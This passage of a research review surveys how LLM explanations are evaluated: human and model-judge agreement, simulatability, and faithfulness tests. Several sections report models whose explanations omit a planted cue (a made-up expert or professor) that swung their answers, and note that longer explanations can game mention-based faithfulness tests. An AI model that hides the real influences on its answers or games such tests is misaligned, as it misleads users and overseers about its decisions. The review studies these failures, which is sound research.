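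If we treat this check as a test of support, 1% of correct answers were unexplained, compared with the 40.2% gap in RGDT-Bench. The task probably accounts for much of the difference. The summaries averaged 226 words in one collection and 340 in the other, and a model could answer most questions by quoting a phrase or noting that it was missing. So the student could check each explanation against the whole source, which few panels can do.

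But nobody else read the same explanations, so we don't know whether another rater would also have passed 99. The student had also helped design the test and knew that every answer in the sample was correct, which makes it easy to read an explanation charitably.

### Agreement beyond chance

With two or more raters, an evaluator can measure raw agreement, the share of identical verdicts. This share can be high even when the raters hardly agree on which explanations are bad.

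*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) evaluates explanations of why a program fails a test. The model gpt-5-mini wrote three explanations for each of eight bugs. Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, saw a short description of each bug's real cause and judged all 24 explanations. They marked each one pass or fail on whether it identified the problem, gave a clear causal chain, suggested usable next steps and was brief. Three model judges applied the same criteria.

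On average, the model judges agreed with individual people 86% of the time on identifying the problem, 74% on clarity, 88% on next steps and 58% on brevity. The judges passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity, while people passed 58%. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria but not on brevity.

That conclusion looks much weaker once we allow for chance. The counts below, derived from the published percentages, compare gpt-5-mini's verdicts on next steps with each person's verdict on the same explanation.

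| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 238 | 22 | 260 |
| Judge fails | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Total | 260 | 28 | 288 |

The raw agreement is (238 + 6) / 288, or 84.7%. But if the judge had passed 260 explanations at random, it would still have agreed with people most of the time, because they also passed 260. The expected agreement is (260/288)² + (28/288)², or 82.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond this:

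κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here the coefficient is (0.847 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.13. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance (*MAASAI*, 2026, a study of an AI system for astronomy).

Another judge, Grok-4.1-fast, passed every explanation on this criterion. Its raw agreement with people was higher, at 90.3%, but its kappa was 0. The same calculation gives a kappa between −0.02 and 0.16 for every judge on every criterion. The judges therefore did about as poorly on the three criteria where Porbeck and colleagues consider them reliable as on brevity.

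Kappa can be low even if the judges are good, because a few disagreements can make it low when nearly all verdicts are passes. The panel members also disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge could match them. The larger problem is the choice of explanations. The published vote shares imply that a majority of the panel didn't fail any of the 24 for misidentifying the problem, being unclear or lacking usable next steps, so the study couldn't show whether the judges would catch an explanation that most people consider bad.

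Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way, but allows for more than two raters, missing ratings and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Alpha can also rank results differently from raw agreement. *RealityBench* (2026) asked people whether video frames were good enough to document physical work. Pairs of raters agreed 88% of the time on a task about attaching a rail and 78% of the time on a task about wiring, but alpha was slightly higher for wiring (0.56, compared with 0.53).

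### Legal expertise

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, examined explanations made of extracts rather than newly written reasons. A classifier read the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and predicted whether the court had found a violation. Two techniques, MaRC and ISR, then picked out the passages that seemed to matter most to the prediction.

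The human evaluation covered ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. One legal expert read the facts of each case, knowing that the court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then saw only selected passages. Each case had three sets of these, one from the first expert and one from each of the two techniques, making 30 sets in total. The second expert judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one.

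Nine of ISR's ten sets and seven of MaRC's failed both tests. Many passages were fragments, such as "stated that, based". MaRC's extracts were apparently enough for the classifier, though not for a lawyer. They scored 0.61 on an automatic measure of sufficiency, which checks whether the classifier stays confident when it sees only the extracts. Passages chosen at random scored 0.25.

The disagreement in the paper's title is between the techniques and one legal expert. No one else judged the 30 sets, so the study can't show how often another lawyer would have reached the same verdict. The expert could probably tell which sets a person had chosen, because those contained whole sentences and paragraphs. Still, a second lawyer would be very unlikely to find a violation in a fragment like "stated that, based".

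Four legal experts used twelve pilot decisions to work out what "support" and "sufficient" should mean. In a later training round, each expert needed about an hour per decision. Namazov and colleagues put the cost of the expert work at thousands of euros, which is why the main study covered only ten cases.

The researchers also tested three model judges, all from 2024 or earlier, on the same 30 sets. Without examples to follow, Llama 3.1 70B agreed most closely with the expert, with a kappa of 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support. Mixtral scored 0.22 and 0.03, and Gemma scored −0.03 and −0.23. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05, almost no agreement, to 0.71, which is quite strong. This is why the researchers say that 30 documents offer only "directional" insight. The sets also come from just ten cases, so they carry less information than 30 unrelated documents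 would.

### When models agree with each other

Namazov and colleagues also gave the judges some of the expert's verdicts and comments as examples, first in their original rough form and then in polished wording. The kappa values for sufficiency were:

| | Rough comments | Polished comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and the expert | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral and the expert | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemma and Mixtral | 0.52 | 0.87 |

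With the polished comments, the two models agreed closely with each other (0.87), but neither came closer to the expert's verdicts. An evaluator who had only the models' verdicts might have taken their agreement as a sign that the judging was reliable.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) also found that clarifying the scoring instructions made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. The study compared five model judges with three collections of human ratings, including physicians' ratings of medical answers. The researchers chose their main comparisons in advance and counted a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

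Agreement is good evidence only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they will agree on everything, but the vote will still be right only 70% of the time. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they probably share many errors. For example, two models that overlook exceptions to rules will both pass the insurance explanation that ignored the waiver.

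Running one judge repeatedly gives even weaker evidence, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Porbeck and colleagues ran each judge 12 times on every explanation. When judging whether the explanations identified the problem, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same verdict all 12 times on 92% of them, while the 12 people were unanimous on 42%. The 92% measures only how consistently one judge repeats itself.

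### People and models rating the same explanations

The largest panel here is in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), where 216 people and 14 model judges rated explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a film. They rated six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", from 1 to 5. About 17 people rated each of the 100 explanations in the human study.

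People's ratings were more spread out than the models'. People disagreed substantially even on the explanations where the models differed least. Alpha among people was between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the type of explanation. The models didn't agree well either. Alpha was 0.21 among the large open models and below 0.06 among both the small models and the proprietary ones. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Some models gave consistently higher ratings than others, which lowers alpha even if they rank the explanations similarly.

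The average ratings are more worrying, because a high rating didn't mean that an explanation was grounded. One set of explanations reported the chain of links that led the recommender to the film. For another set, the model writing the explanations was given neither the viewer's history nor any information about how the recommender worked, so it made up preferences for the viewer. People gave the invented explanations the highest average of the five types, 3.63, and the real ones the lowest, 3.12. The model judges also rated the real ones lowest, at 2.61, and gave the invented ones 3.55. The real explanations were only about one sentence long, and both groups gave longer texts higher ratings, so these results don't show that either group prefers falsehood.

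In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared people with GPT-4o and a small Mistral model as raters of explanations of a program that classifies iris flowers. They concluded that the models could rate explanations on subjective statements, such as whether an explanation was satisfying, but were not ready to replace people. The recommender study casts doubt on using models even for these subjective ratings when the purpose depends on whether the explanations are true.

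Some researchers argue that a model judge is good enough if it agrees with people more than they agree with each other. In *COMPREHEND* (2026), at least three crowd workers scored each of 30 sets of texts for faithfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.4 mini's scores correlated more strongly with the workers' scores than those scores did with each other, and the researchers took this as validation of the judge.

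This test is easier to pass than it seems. Suppose each worker's scores correlate at 0.7 with the average of a very large panel, the judge's scores correlate with that average at 0.75, and all their errors are independent. Two workers' scores will then correlate at only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while the judge's scores will correlate at 0.53 with each worker's. The judge passes because it agrees with each worker more than the workers agree with each other, although its scores account for only 56% of the variation in the large panel's average. The researchers had also used an AI tool, Claude Code, to identify low-quality workers. This may have removed careless people, but could also have removed people who disagreed with models for good reasons.

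### Whether raters can check grounding

In the recommender study, people rated recommendations made for somebody else. They saw three films from that person's viewing history but not the data the recommender had used, so they couldn't have identified most invented preferences.

People do much better when they can see the source and the question is narrow. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions from official policies. Three raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness and correctness. In *EverydayBench* (2026), two people checked whether web pages supported an AI agent's claims, and separately scored the agent's work against a list of requirements.

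| Study | What people judged | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | groundedness of 39 answers | alpha 0.89 |
| *EverydayBench* | whether a page supports a claim, 90 pairs | kappa 0.81 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | correctness of 43 answers | alpha 0.69 |
| *EverydayBench* | 72 scores against requirements | kappa 0.64 |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | opinions of 100 explanations | alpha 0.04 to 0.11 |

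In both studies that asked about support, people agreed more on support than on whether the work was good or correct, though the coefficients aren't strictly comparable. This is encouraging for the unexplained fraction, which depends on judgments of support. The model judge in *EverydayBench*, GPT-5.4, also agreed fairly well with people on whether a page supported a claim (average kappa 0.71). However, checking one claim against one page is easier than auditing a whole explanation.

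Time is another limit. Sun's participants took about 20 minutes to read the instructions, try a practice example and rank explanations for ten claims and two attention checks. They spent less than two minutes on each claim, which required reading two documents and three explanations and producing five rankings. The legal experts spent about an hour on a single decision. Sun's participants probably did not check the evidence thoroughly, even if they were able to.

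Expertise matters most when the source is hard to interpret. Anyone can check whether a student's file gives a distance of 13 km, but it takes legal training to see that a set of facts is missing something a court would need. None of these studies gave the same explanations to experts and lay readers, so we can't tell from them how much the verdicts would have differed. An evaluator could find out with little extra work by having one expert recheck a sample of the explanations the lay panel passed, since any defects the panel missed would be in those.

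Sometimes a program checks grounding instead of the panel. Porbeck and colleagues used one that passed any explanation with at least two references to the code, such as line numbers or function names. They describe this as a rough proxy. An explanation could pass by citing two lines that have nothing to do with the bug.

### Errors and different standards

Low agreement may mean that some raters made mistakes or that they applied different standards. In the travel-grant example, an auditor might misread the student's income. But two auditors who both read the file correctly could still disagree about the explanation that added an unsupported remark to two sufficient reasons, because they applied different standards.

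Agreement among trained raters also varies widely with the question. The clinical-trial questions came partly from an earlier study that measured agreement on each one, and Laï-king and Paroubek reproduce its figures. Kappa was 1.00 on whether a summary gave the trial's registration number, but 0.49 on whether it described how participants were assigned to groups and 0.38 on whether it described the trial's design. Laï-king and Paroubek assume that low agreement reflects an imprecise criterion. That seems right here, since careless raters are unlikely to have agreed perfectly on the registration number in the same summaries.

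The four legal experts met after each round to discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines. They agreed, for example, to count any passage that gives some support as supporting, even if it is far from sufficient. When they later judged individual passages, alpha was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Such discussion can remove confusion, but it can also teach raters to share a debatable standard, so higher agreement afterwards doesn't prove that the standard is right.

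Evaluators can often tell whether a disagreement comes from an error or from different standards by asking raters to name the reason they consider missing or false. If one rater points to a waiver and the other then changes their verdict, the disagreement came from an error. If both know about the waiver and still disagree, they probably have different standards. A majority vote helps with errors unless most raters make the same one. When standards differ, the vote only reflects the more popular standard, so reporting the unexplained fraction under each is more informative.

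On some questions, raters may disagree without anyone being wrong. Wardatzky and colleagues, for example, asked people whether an explanation made them want to watch a film. In the software study, the 12 participants did not agree unanimously on the brevity of any explanation, and they rated brevity the hardest criterion to judge. A model judge that passes 90% of the texts is clearly more tolerant of length than these participants were, but they shared no standard for it to match.

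### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding when a model may replace human raters. At least three people must rate the same items. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest.

Suppose Ana and Ben consider an explanation supported, Cora doesn't, and the model agrees with Ana and Ben. When Cora is left out, the model agrees with both remaining raters and Cora agrees with neither, so the model wins. When Ana is left out, she and the model each agree with Ben and disagree with Cora, so they tie, which counts as a win for both.

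The evaluator repeats this for every item. If the model does better than Cora on 18 of 100 explanations, Cora does better on 22, and they tie on 60, then the model scores 78% and Cora 82%, with ties counted for both. Because the model is cheaper and faster, it can score lower than Cora and still pass, as long as a statistical test shows that its score is higher than hers minus an allowance, ε. In this example, the model passes with ε = 0.2 (t ≈ 2.5) but fails with ε = 0.1 (t ≈ 0.9). The model can replace the panel if it passes against at least half of the members, after a correction for running several tests.

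This is clearly better than reporting a correlation and judging it to be high, because it compares the model with the people it would replace and accounts for their disagreement. But the result can depend heavily on ε, as the example shows. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. The rule is therefore most lenient in work for which people hire experts, where mistakes may also do the most harm.

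Many panels are too small for the test. The clinical-trial and legal studies had only one person judge each explanation, and *EverydayBench* had two. The software study had plenty of raters but only 24 explanations.

The software study also shows how a useless judge could pass a comparison with human raters. For each explanation, at least half of the 12 people passed its next steps. A judge that passed everything would therefore have agreed with more of the other 11 people than a person who failed the explanation did, and with as many as a person who passed it. It would have matched or beaten all 12 people on every explanation without reading any of them. Grok-4.1-fast did pass every explanation, and its kappa was 0. An evaluator can prevent this by including enough explanations with known defects.

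The test also treats the panel's view as the standard. If most people give high marks to invented reasons, as in the recommender study, a model can pass by doing the same. To judge grounding, the raters therefore need the sources and enough time to check them before their verdicts are used to approve a model as their replacement. Approval covers only the model, instructions and type of explanation tested, so a new version of the judge has to be tested again.

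## Behavioural tests: do the explanations tell us what the model will do?

Suppose a model approves a travel grant and explains that the student lives 16 km away and her household earns £24,000. Both facts are in her file and the college's rule requires nothing else, so an auditor counts the answer as explained. A panel might also prefer this explanation to a baseline's because it is short and clear. But the same model might refuse a second student with the same distance and income because he studies part-time, which the rule doesn't mention. The explanation would then misrepresent how the model decides. Neither the win rate nor the unexplained fraction could reveal this, because judges and auditors only read what the model wrote about the first student, and finding the problem requires giving the model the second student's file.

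### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. A typical test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The evaluator picks a related question, such as a similar file with a different income.
3. An observer sees both questions and the model's first answer, and predicts its second answer.
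4. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers the related question, and the evaluator scores both predictions against that answer.

The observer has to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Step 3 is needed because the observer can often predict the second answer from the first alone. The simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

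An observer who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy goes from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they misled the observer.

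### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who introduced this measure, applied it to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most questions gave a short profile and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The related question was usually another real profile from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. They used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers.

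The explanations raised the observers' average accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so even at the top of that range, nearly two-thirds of the observers' errors remained. The NSG also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% across models for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations didn't help or lowered accuracy.

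The study also counted "highly misleading" explanations, which led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Among the ten models with published figures, their share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A reader could easily accept that principle as sufficient grounds for the first answer, and nothing in the explanation suggests that the pedestrians' sex mattered.

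Some prediction errors have causes other than the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that trivial changes in spacing or punctuation can change its answer. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of run-to-run variation by having two models answer repeatedly. An observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% with Qwen3-32B and 91.0% with Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. Sensitivity to punctuation probably matters little here, since the researchers wrote most of the profiles from fixed templates.

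A more serious question is how much of the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. They take the difference, which appeared in all five families, as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. But between 88% and 95% of the gain survived the swap, and that part can't come from self-knowledge, because a different model wrote the text. More likely, the models respond to the same facts in similar ways, so one model's explanation helps predict another's answers. A good NSG shows that explanations contain useful information about behaviour, but only a small part of the gain is evidence that the model is reporting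 on itself.

### People gained much less than models

Mayne and colleagues describe their metric as showing whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour, but all of their observers were models. Hong and Roth (January 2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models as observers. They took yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge and altered each in seven ways. "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions, first without and then with its explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

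People's prediction accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. That is around 15 more correct predictions in 700, and we can't tell whether the gain could be due to chance without knowing how many people changed a right prediction to a wrong one. Accuracy rose 6 points when the altered question included extra facts but fell 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written it. Hong and Roth's claim that explanations "consistently improve" people's predictions is therefore too strong. Some of the added confidence may come from looking at the same question twice.

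The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations help when they contain a criterion readers can apply to the new question. Several people succeeded this way, but others followed a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A reader inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

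Model observers gained far more on these questions. Averaged over explanations from three models, a weaker observer gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. However, observers could apparently decline to predict, which counted as a miss. Before seeing explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one set, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of its gain may therefore come from answering more often rather than predicting more accurately.

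On the questions that both answered, the stand-in model matched the volunteers' predictions 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. If both said yes about half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa would be only about 0.2. A model observer is therefore a poor substitute for a person here, and we can't use its gain from explanations to estimate how much a person would learn.

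*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using GPT-5-mini rather than people as the observer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same encyclopedia passage. Some explanations came from the models themselves, and others came from an attribution method, which alters parts of the passage to find which most affect the answer. The figures show how many percentage points each kind added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

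| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Rewriting the evidence as one fluent sentence, instead of quoting the influential sentence in a clumsy template, removed most of its value. A judge who rewards polish would probably prefer the fluent version.

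The large advantage of chains of thought is harder to interpret, because the January study found none and, if anything, its post-hoc explanations did slightly better. In the June study, both questions were about the same passage, so a chain of thought that works through the passage can reveal the answer to the second question. In one of the paper's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought states that the passage doesn't mention that office, so the observer hardly needed to learn how the model reasons. Llama's chains of thought also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

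### A cause that the explanations left out

Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the made-up expert is a behavioural test of another kind, because it compares each answer with the one the model gives when the expert is absent. The comparison is necessary because the models chose the named wrong option about 22% of the time anyway. The results varied between models:

| Model | Effect of the sentence | Explanations crediting the expert |
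|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

A fourth model, added later, also credited the expert in no more than 1.8% of its explanations. Qwen3-8B's higher figure overstates how often it acknowledged the expert's influence, because it mentioned the expert in 16.7% of cases where it had resisted the expert's suggestion but in only 3.1% of cases where it had followed it.

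The count seems reliable. Eftekharizadeh read every mention that the detection program found and searched the remaining explanations for any it had missed. Among 8,464 explanations, the search found eight more. In seven of these, a limit of 48 tokens (roughly 35 words) had cut the text off just before the word for the expert. That limit is a weakness of the experiment, since longer explanations might have mentioned the expert.

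An observer who read one of these explanations would expect the model to give the same answer without the expert, and would usually be wrong. But a simulatability test can detect this only if some of the related questions add or remove the expert. The 7,000 pairs in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* varied the facts in each profile, so a good NSG on those pairs doesn't rule out hidden influences like this.

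The planted-cue result also comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such cues reliably, and that Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a cue no longer changes the answer, there is no influence for the explanation to mention, and the test reveals little about whether the explanation would mention a subtler one.

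### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a cue does not prove an explanation unfaithful. A model performs a very large number of simultaneous operations, and a few sentences can report only a small part of them. An explanation that omits the cue may therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it does report. Their three kinds of evidence come from models that changed their answers after seeing a cue, such as a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion.

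First, they took chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and replaced the whole text with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the text had influenced those answers.

Second, they had the models answer each question 128 times. If n attempts ended in the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k attempts is

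faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% at k = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

The 90% figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A model could therefore reach this figure while leaving the professor out of seven explanations in eight, and users normally see only one. The chance of at least one mention also can't fall as the number of attempts rises, so an upward curve proves little by itself. The researchers reply that two other hints, hidden in the formatting, produced nearly flat curves in the small models, which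 they would not expect if mentions were due to luck. But a 0.1% chance per attempt would also produce a nearly flat curve, reaching 1.6% after 16 attempts.

Their model judge adds to the uncertainty. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine, and it found only 31% of the genuine ones. A single false report among 16 attempts is enough to count a question as a success. They repeated the three-dots test, and another that makes the model unlearn individual steps, on explanations containing no hint words. The results held up, but that doesn't correct the faithful@k figures.

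The third kind of evidence is the most convincing. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint, without mentioning it, and placed it after the original question with the hint removed. They then measured the indirect effect of the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | reasoning written without it)

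With the professor's hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the reasoning, which was not just added afterwards. Still, a model could adopt the professor's answer, argue for it, and then rely on that argument. A reader would see the argument without learning why the model argued for that option.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a cause doesn't prove the stated reasons false, and Eftekharizadeh agrees that a transcript alone can't settle the question. But an explanation that omits a factor with a 65-percentage-point effect is a bad guide to the model's behaviour, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

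The objection is weaker against the unexplained fraction, which measures whether an explanation supports the answer, not whether it names what caused the answer. A well-supported explanation can therefore pass without mentioning the professor. If a model honestly credits the professor, its answer still counts as unexplained unless the auditor accepts a professor's opinion as support.

If an explanation for approving a travel grant gives only the student's distance, the auditor should count the answer as unexplained even if the model also checked the income, because the label describes what the reader received, not whether the model skipped a step. Allowing 16 attempts, and passing an answer if any of them includes the income, would make such answers look far better explained than they are. If the model included the income in one explanation out of eight, about 88% of these answers would pass,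 while most readers would still get an incomplete explanation. An auditor can ask the model for the missing reason, but should report answers that needed a follow-up question separately.

### Enough for the model or enough for the auditor

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) use "sufficient" in a second sense, to mean that an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's own output. Their measure, self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff), does not require choosing a hint or a list of features in advance. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. The evaluator then gives the same model the explanation and asks it to write other inputs that the explanation could fit. Finally, the model answers those inputs, and the evaluator compares the new answers with the original one.

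For example, if the explanation for a grant is only that the student lives 12 km away, the model might invent students at that distance with many different incomes. If it approves some and refuses others, the distance wasn't sufficient. But if the model wrongly ignores income, it will approve all of them and the explanation will score well on SCSuff. An auditor would still fail the explanation, because the college's rule has conditions on both distance and income.

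The result also depends on which inputs the evaluator considers possible. If every applicant came from a low-income household, distance alone would be enough to predict approval. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever a model's output can vary among inputs that fit the same explanation, that explanation may be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. Letting the model write the alternative inputs is meant to favour the model, since the explanation only has to work for cases the model generates as plausible. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient.

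This is consistent with the positive results from Mayne and colleagues, because an explanation can fix a third of an observer's errors and still be far from determining the answer. The studies differ on whether larger models explain themselves better. SCSuff scores were only weakly related to model size, while the NSG rose with size in the Qwen 3 family and showed no clear trend among the closed models.

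Narrower tests also give mixed results. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) changed the factors that eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models had named as most important, and the higher-ranked factors generally had more effect. It concentrated on the top three, so an explanation could still omit an important factor. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models what change to an input would alter their decision. The edits they suggested usually did so, but only because they were much larger than necessary, like telling a student whose household earns £26,000 that an income of £5,000 would have secured the grant. Attempts at small edits could be misleading.

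### Length and faithfulness

A model can pass some behavioural tests by writing longer explanations. One common test inserts a random word into a question and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. A model that copies the whole question into its explanation will always pass, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*.

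They propose also counting the inserted words that didn't change the answer, and measuring whether explanations mention the influential words more often than the others. Their score, phi-CCT, is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. In this invented example, 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer:

| Style | Mentions of the 20 influential words | Mentions of the other 80 | Correlation |
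|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 (40%) | 8 (10%) | 0.33 |
| Long | 16 (80%) | 40 (50%) | 0.24 |
| Copies the question | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | none |

The long style mentions twice as many influential words as the short style, but it also mentions half of the irrelevant ones. It may suit a reader checking for hidden influences, but it won't suit one who wants to know what mattered. The correlation is higher for the short style here mainly because few of the words were influential. In both styles, the mention rates for influential and irrelevant words differ by 30 percentage points, and an AUROC calculated from either style alone would be 65%. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a later version of the study, therefore adds an AUROC-based score that doesn't depend on how many of the words are influential and combines a model's results at several lengths.

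The original study compared 31 models before and after training to follow instructions. Differences in faithfulness were often due to length. Longer explanations mentioned more of the influential words, but also more irrelevant ones. Larger models scored better, and the later version found the same among 75 models. These tests inserted single words, most of which had little effect on the answer, so they may not show how well a model reports its reasons in a complicated case.

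Short explanations can also be enough to justify an answer. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, found that models often kept their accuracy with much shorter explanations, though accuracy fell when the explanations were compressed too far. Length alone is therefore a poor sign of whether an explanation supports the answer or is faithful, and evaluators should report length alongside any score that counts mentions.

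### Highly rated and not useful

People usually read explanations to make a decision, such as whether to rely on a forecast. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether model judges did better on five tasks with explanations than without them. The explanations had received high quality ratings in an earlier study. They described in prose what had driven another program's forecasts, so they were not a model's explanations of its own answers.

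In four of the tasks, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In the fifth, accuracy fell from 30% to 15%, perhaps because a coherent story made a failing forecast look sound. One task included a placebo, a text that looked like an explanation but had no useful content. It raised the judges' confidence too, which suggests that the mere presence of a text produced the extra confidence. This could also explain why the confidence of Hong and Roth's volunteers rose much more than their accuracy.

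All the decision-makers in these tasks were models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's trust in different styles of explanation, and their preferences among them, didn't predict how well they performed on the same decision tasks. A system could therefore have a high win rate without helping people make better decisions.

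How closely the win rate or the unexplained fraction tracks a model's behaviour remains largely unmeasured. Mayne and colleagues, Hong and Roth, Eftekharizadeh, Zaman and Srivastava, and Siegel and colleagues all tested how explanations relate to a model's answers, but none reports side-by-side preferences for the same explanations or an audit of their support. SCSuff measures sufficiency only for the model's own output, and *Quality Without Usefulness* relied on quality ratings from an earlier study. Arunkumar collected ratings of correctness and quality for the same explanations, and high marks for correct reasons barely distinguished the explanations that would work from the rest. But a program applying the rules determined what would work, so this result doesn't show whether explanations that judges prefer, or that auditors pass, better predict what the model will do next.

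## Statistical theory: sample size and correcting for a judge's errors

Every win rate and unexplained fraction comes from a sample of questions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different number. If a model did the judging, some of its verdicts are also wrong. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but not the judge's error rate, because a judge that misses 40% of unexplained answers will miss about 40% of them in a larger sample too.

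### How far off a win rate can be

Suppose a system's explanations win 60 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One simple method adds two wins and two losses first, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples:

62/104 ± 1.96 × √(0.596 × 0.404 / 104) = 0.596 ± 0.094

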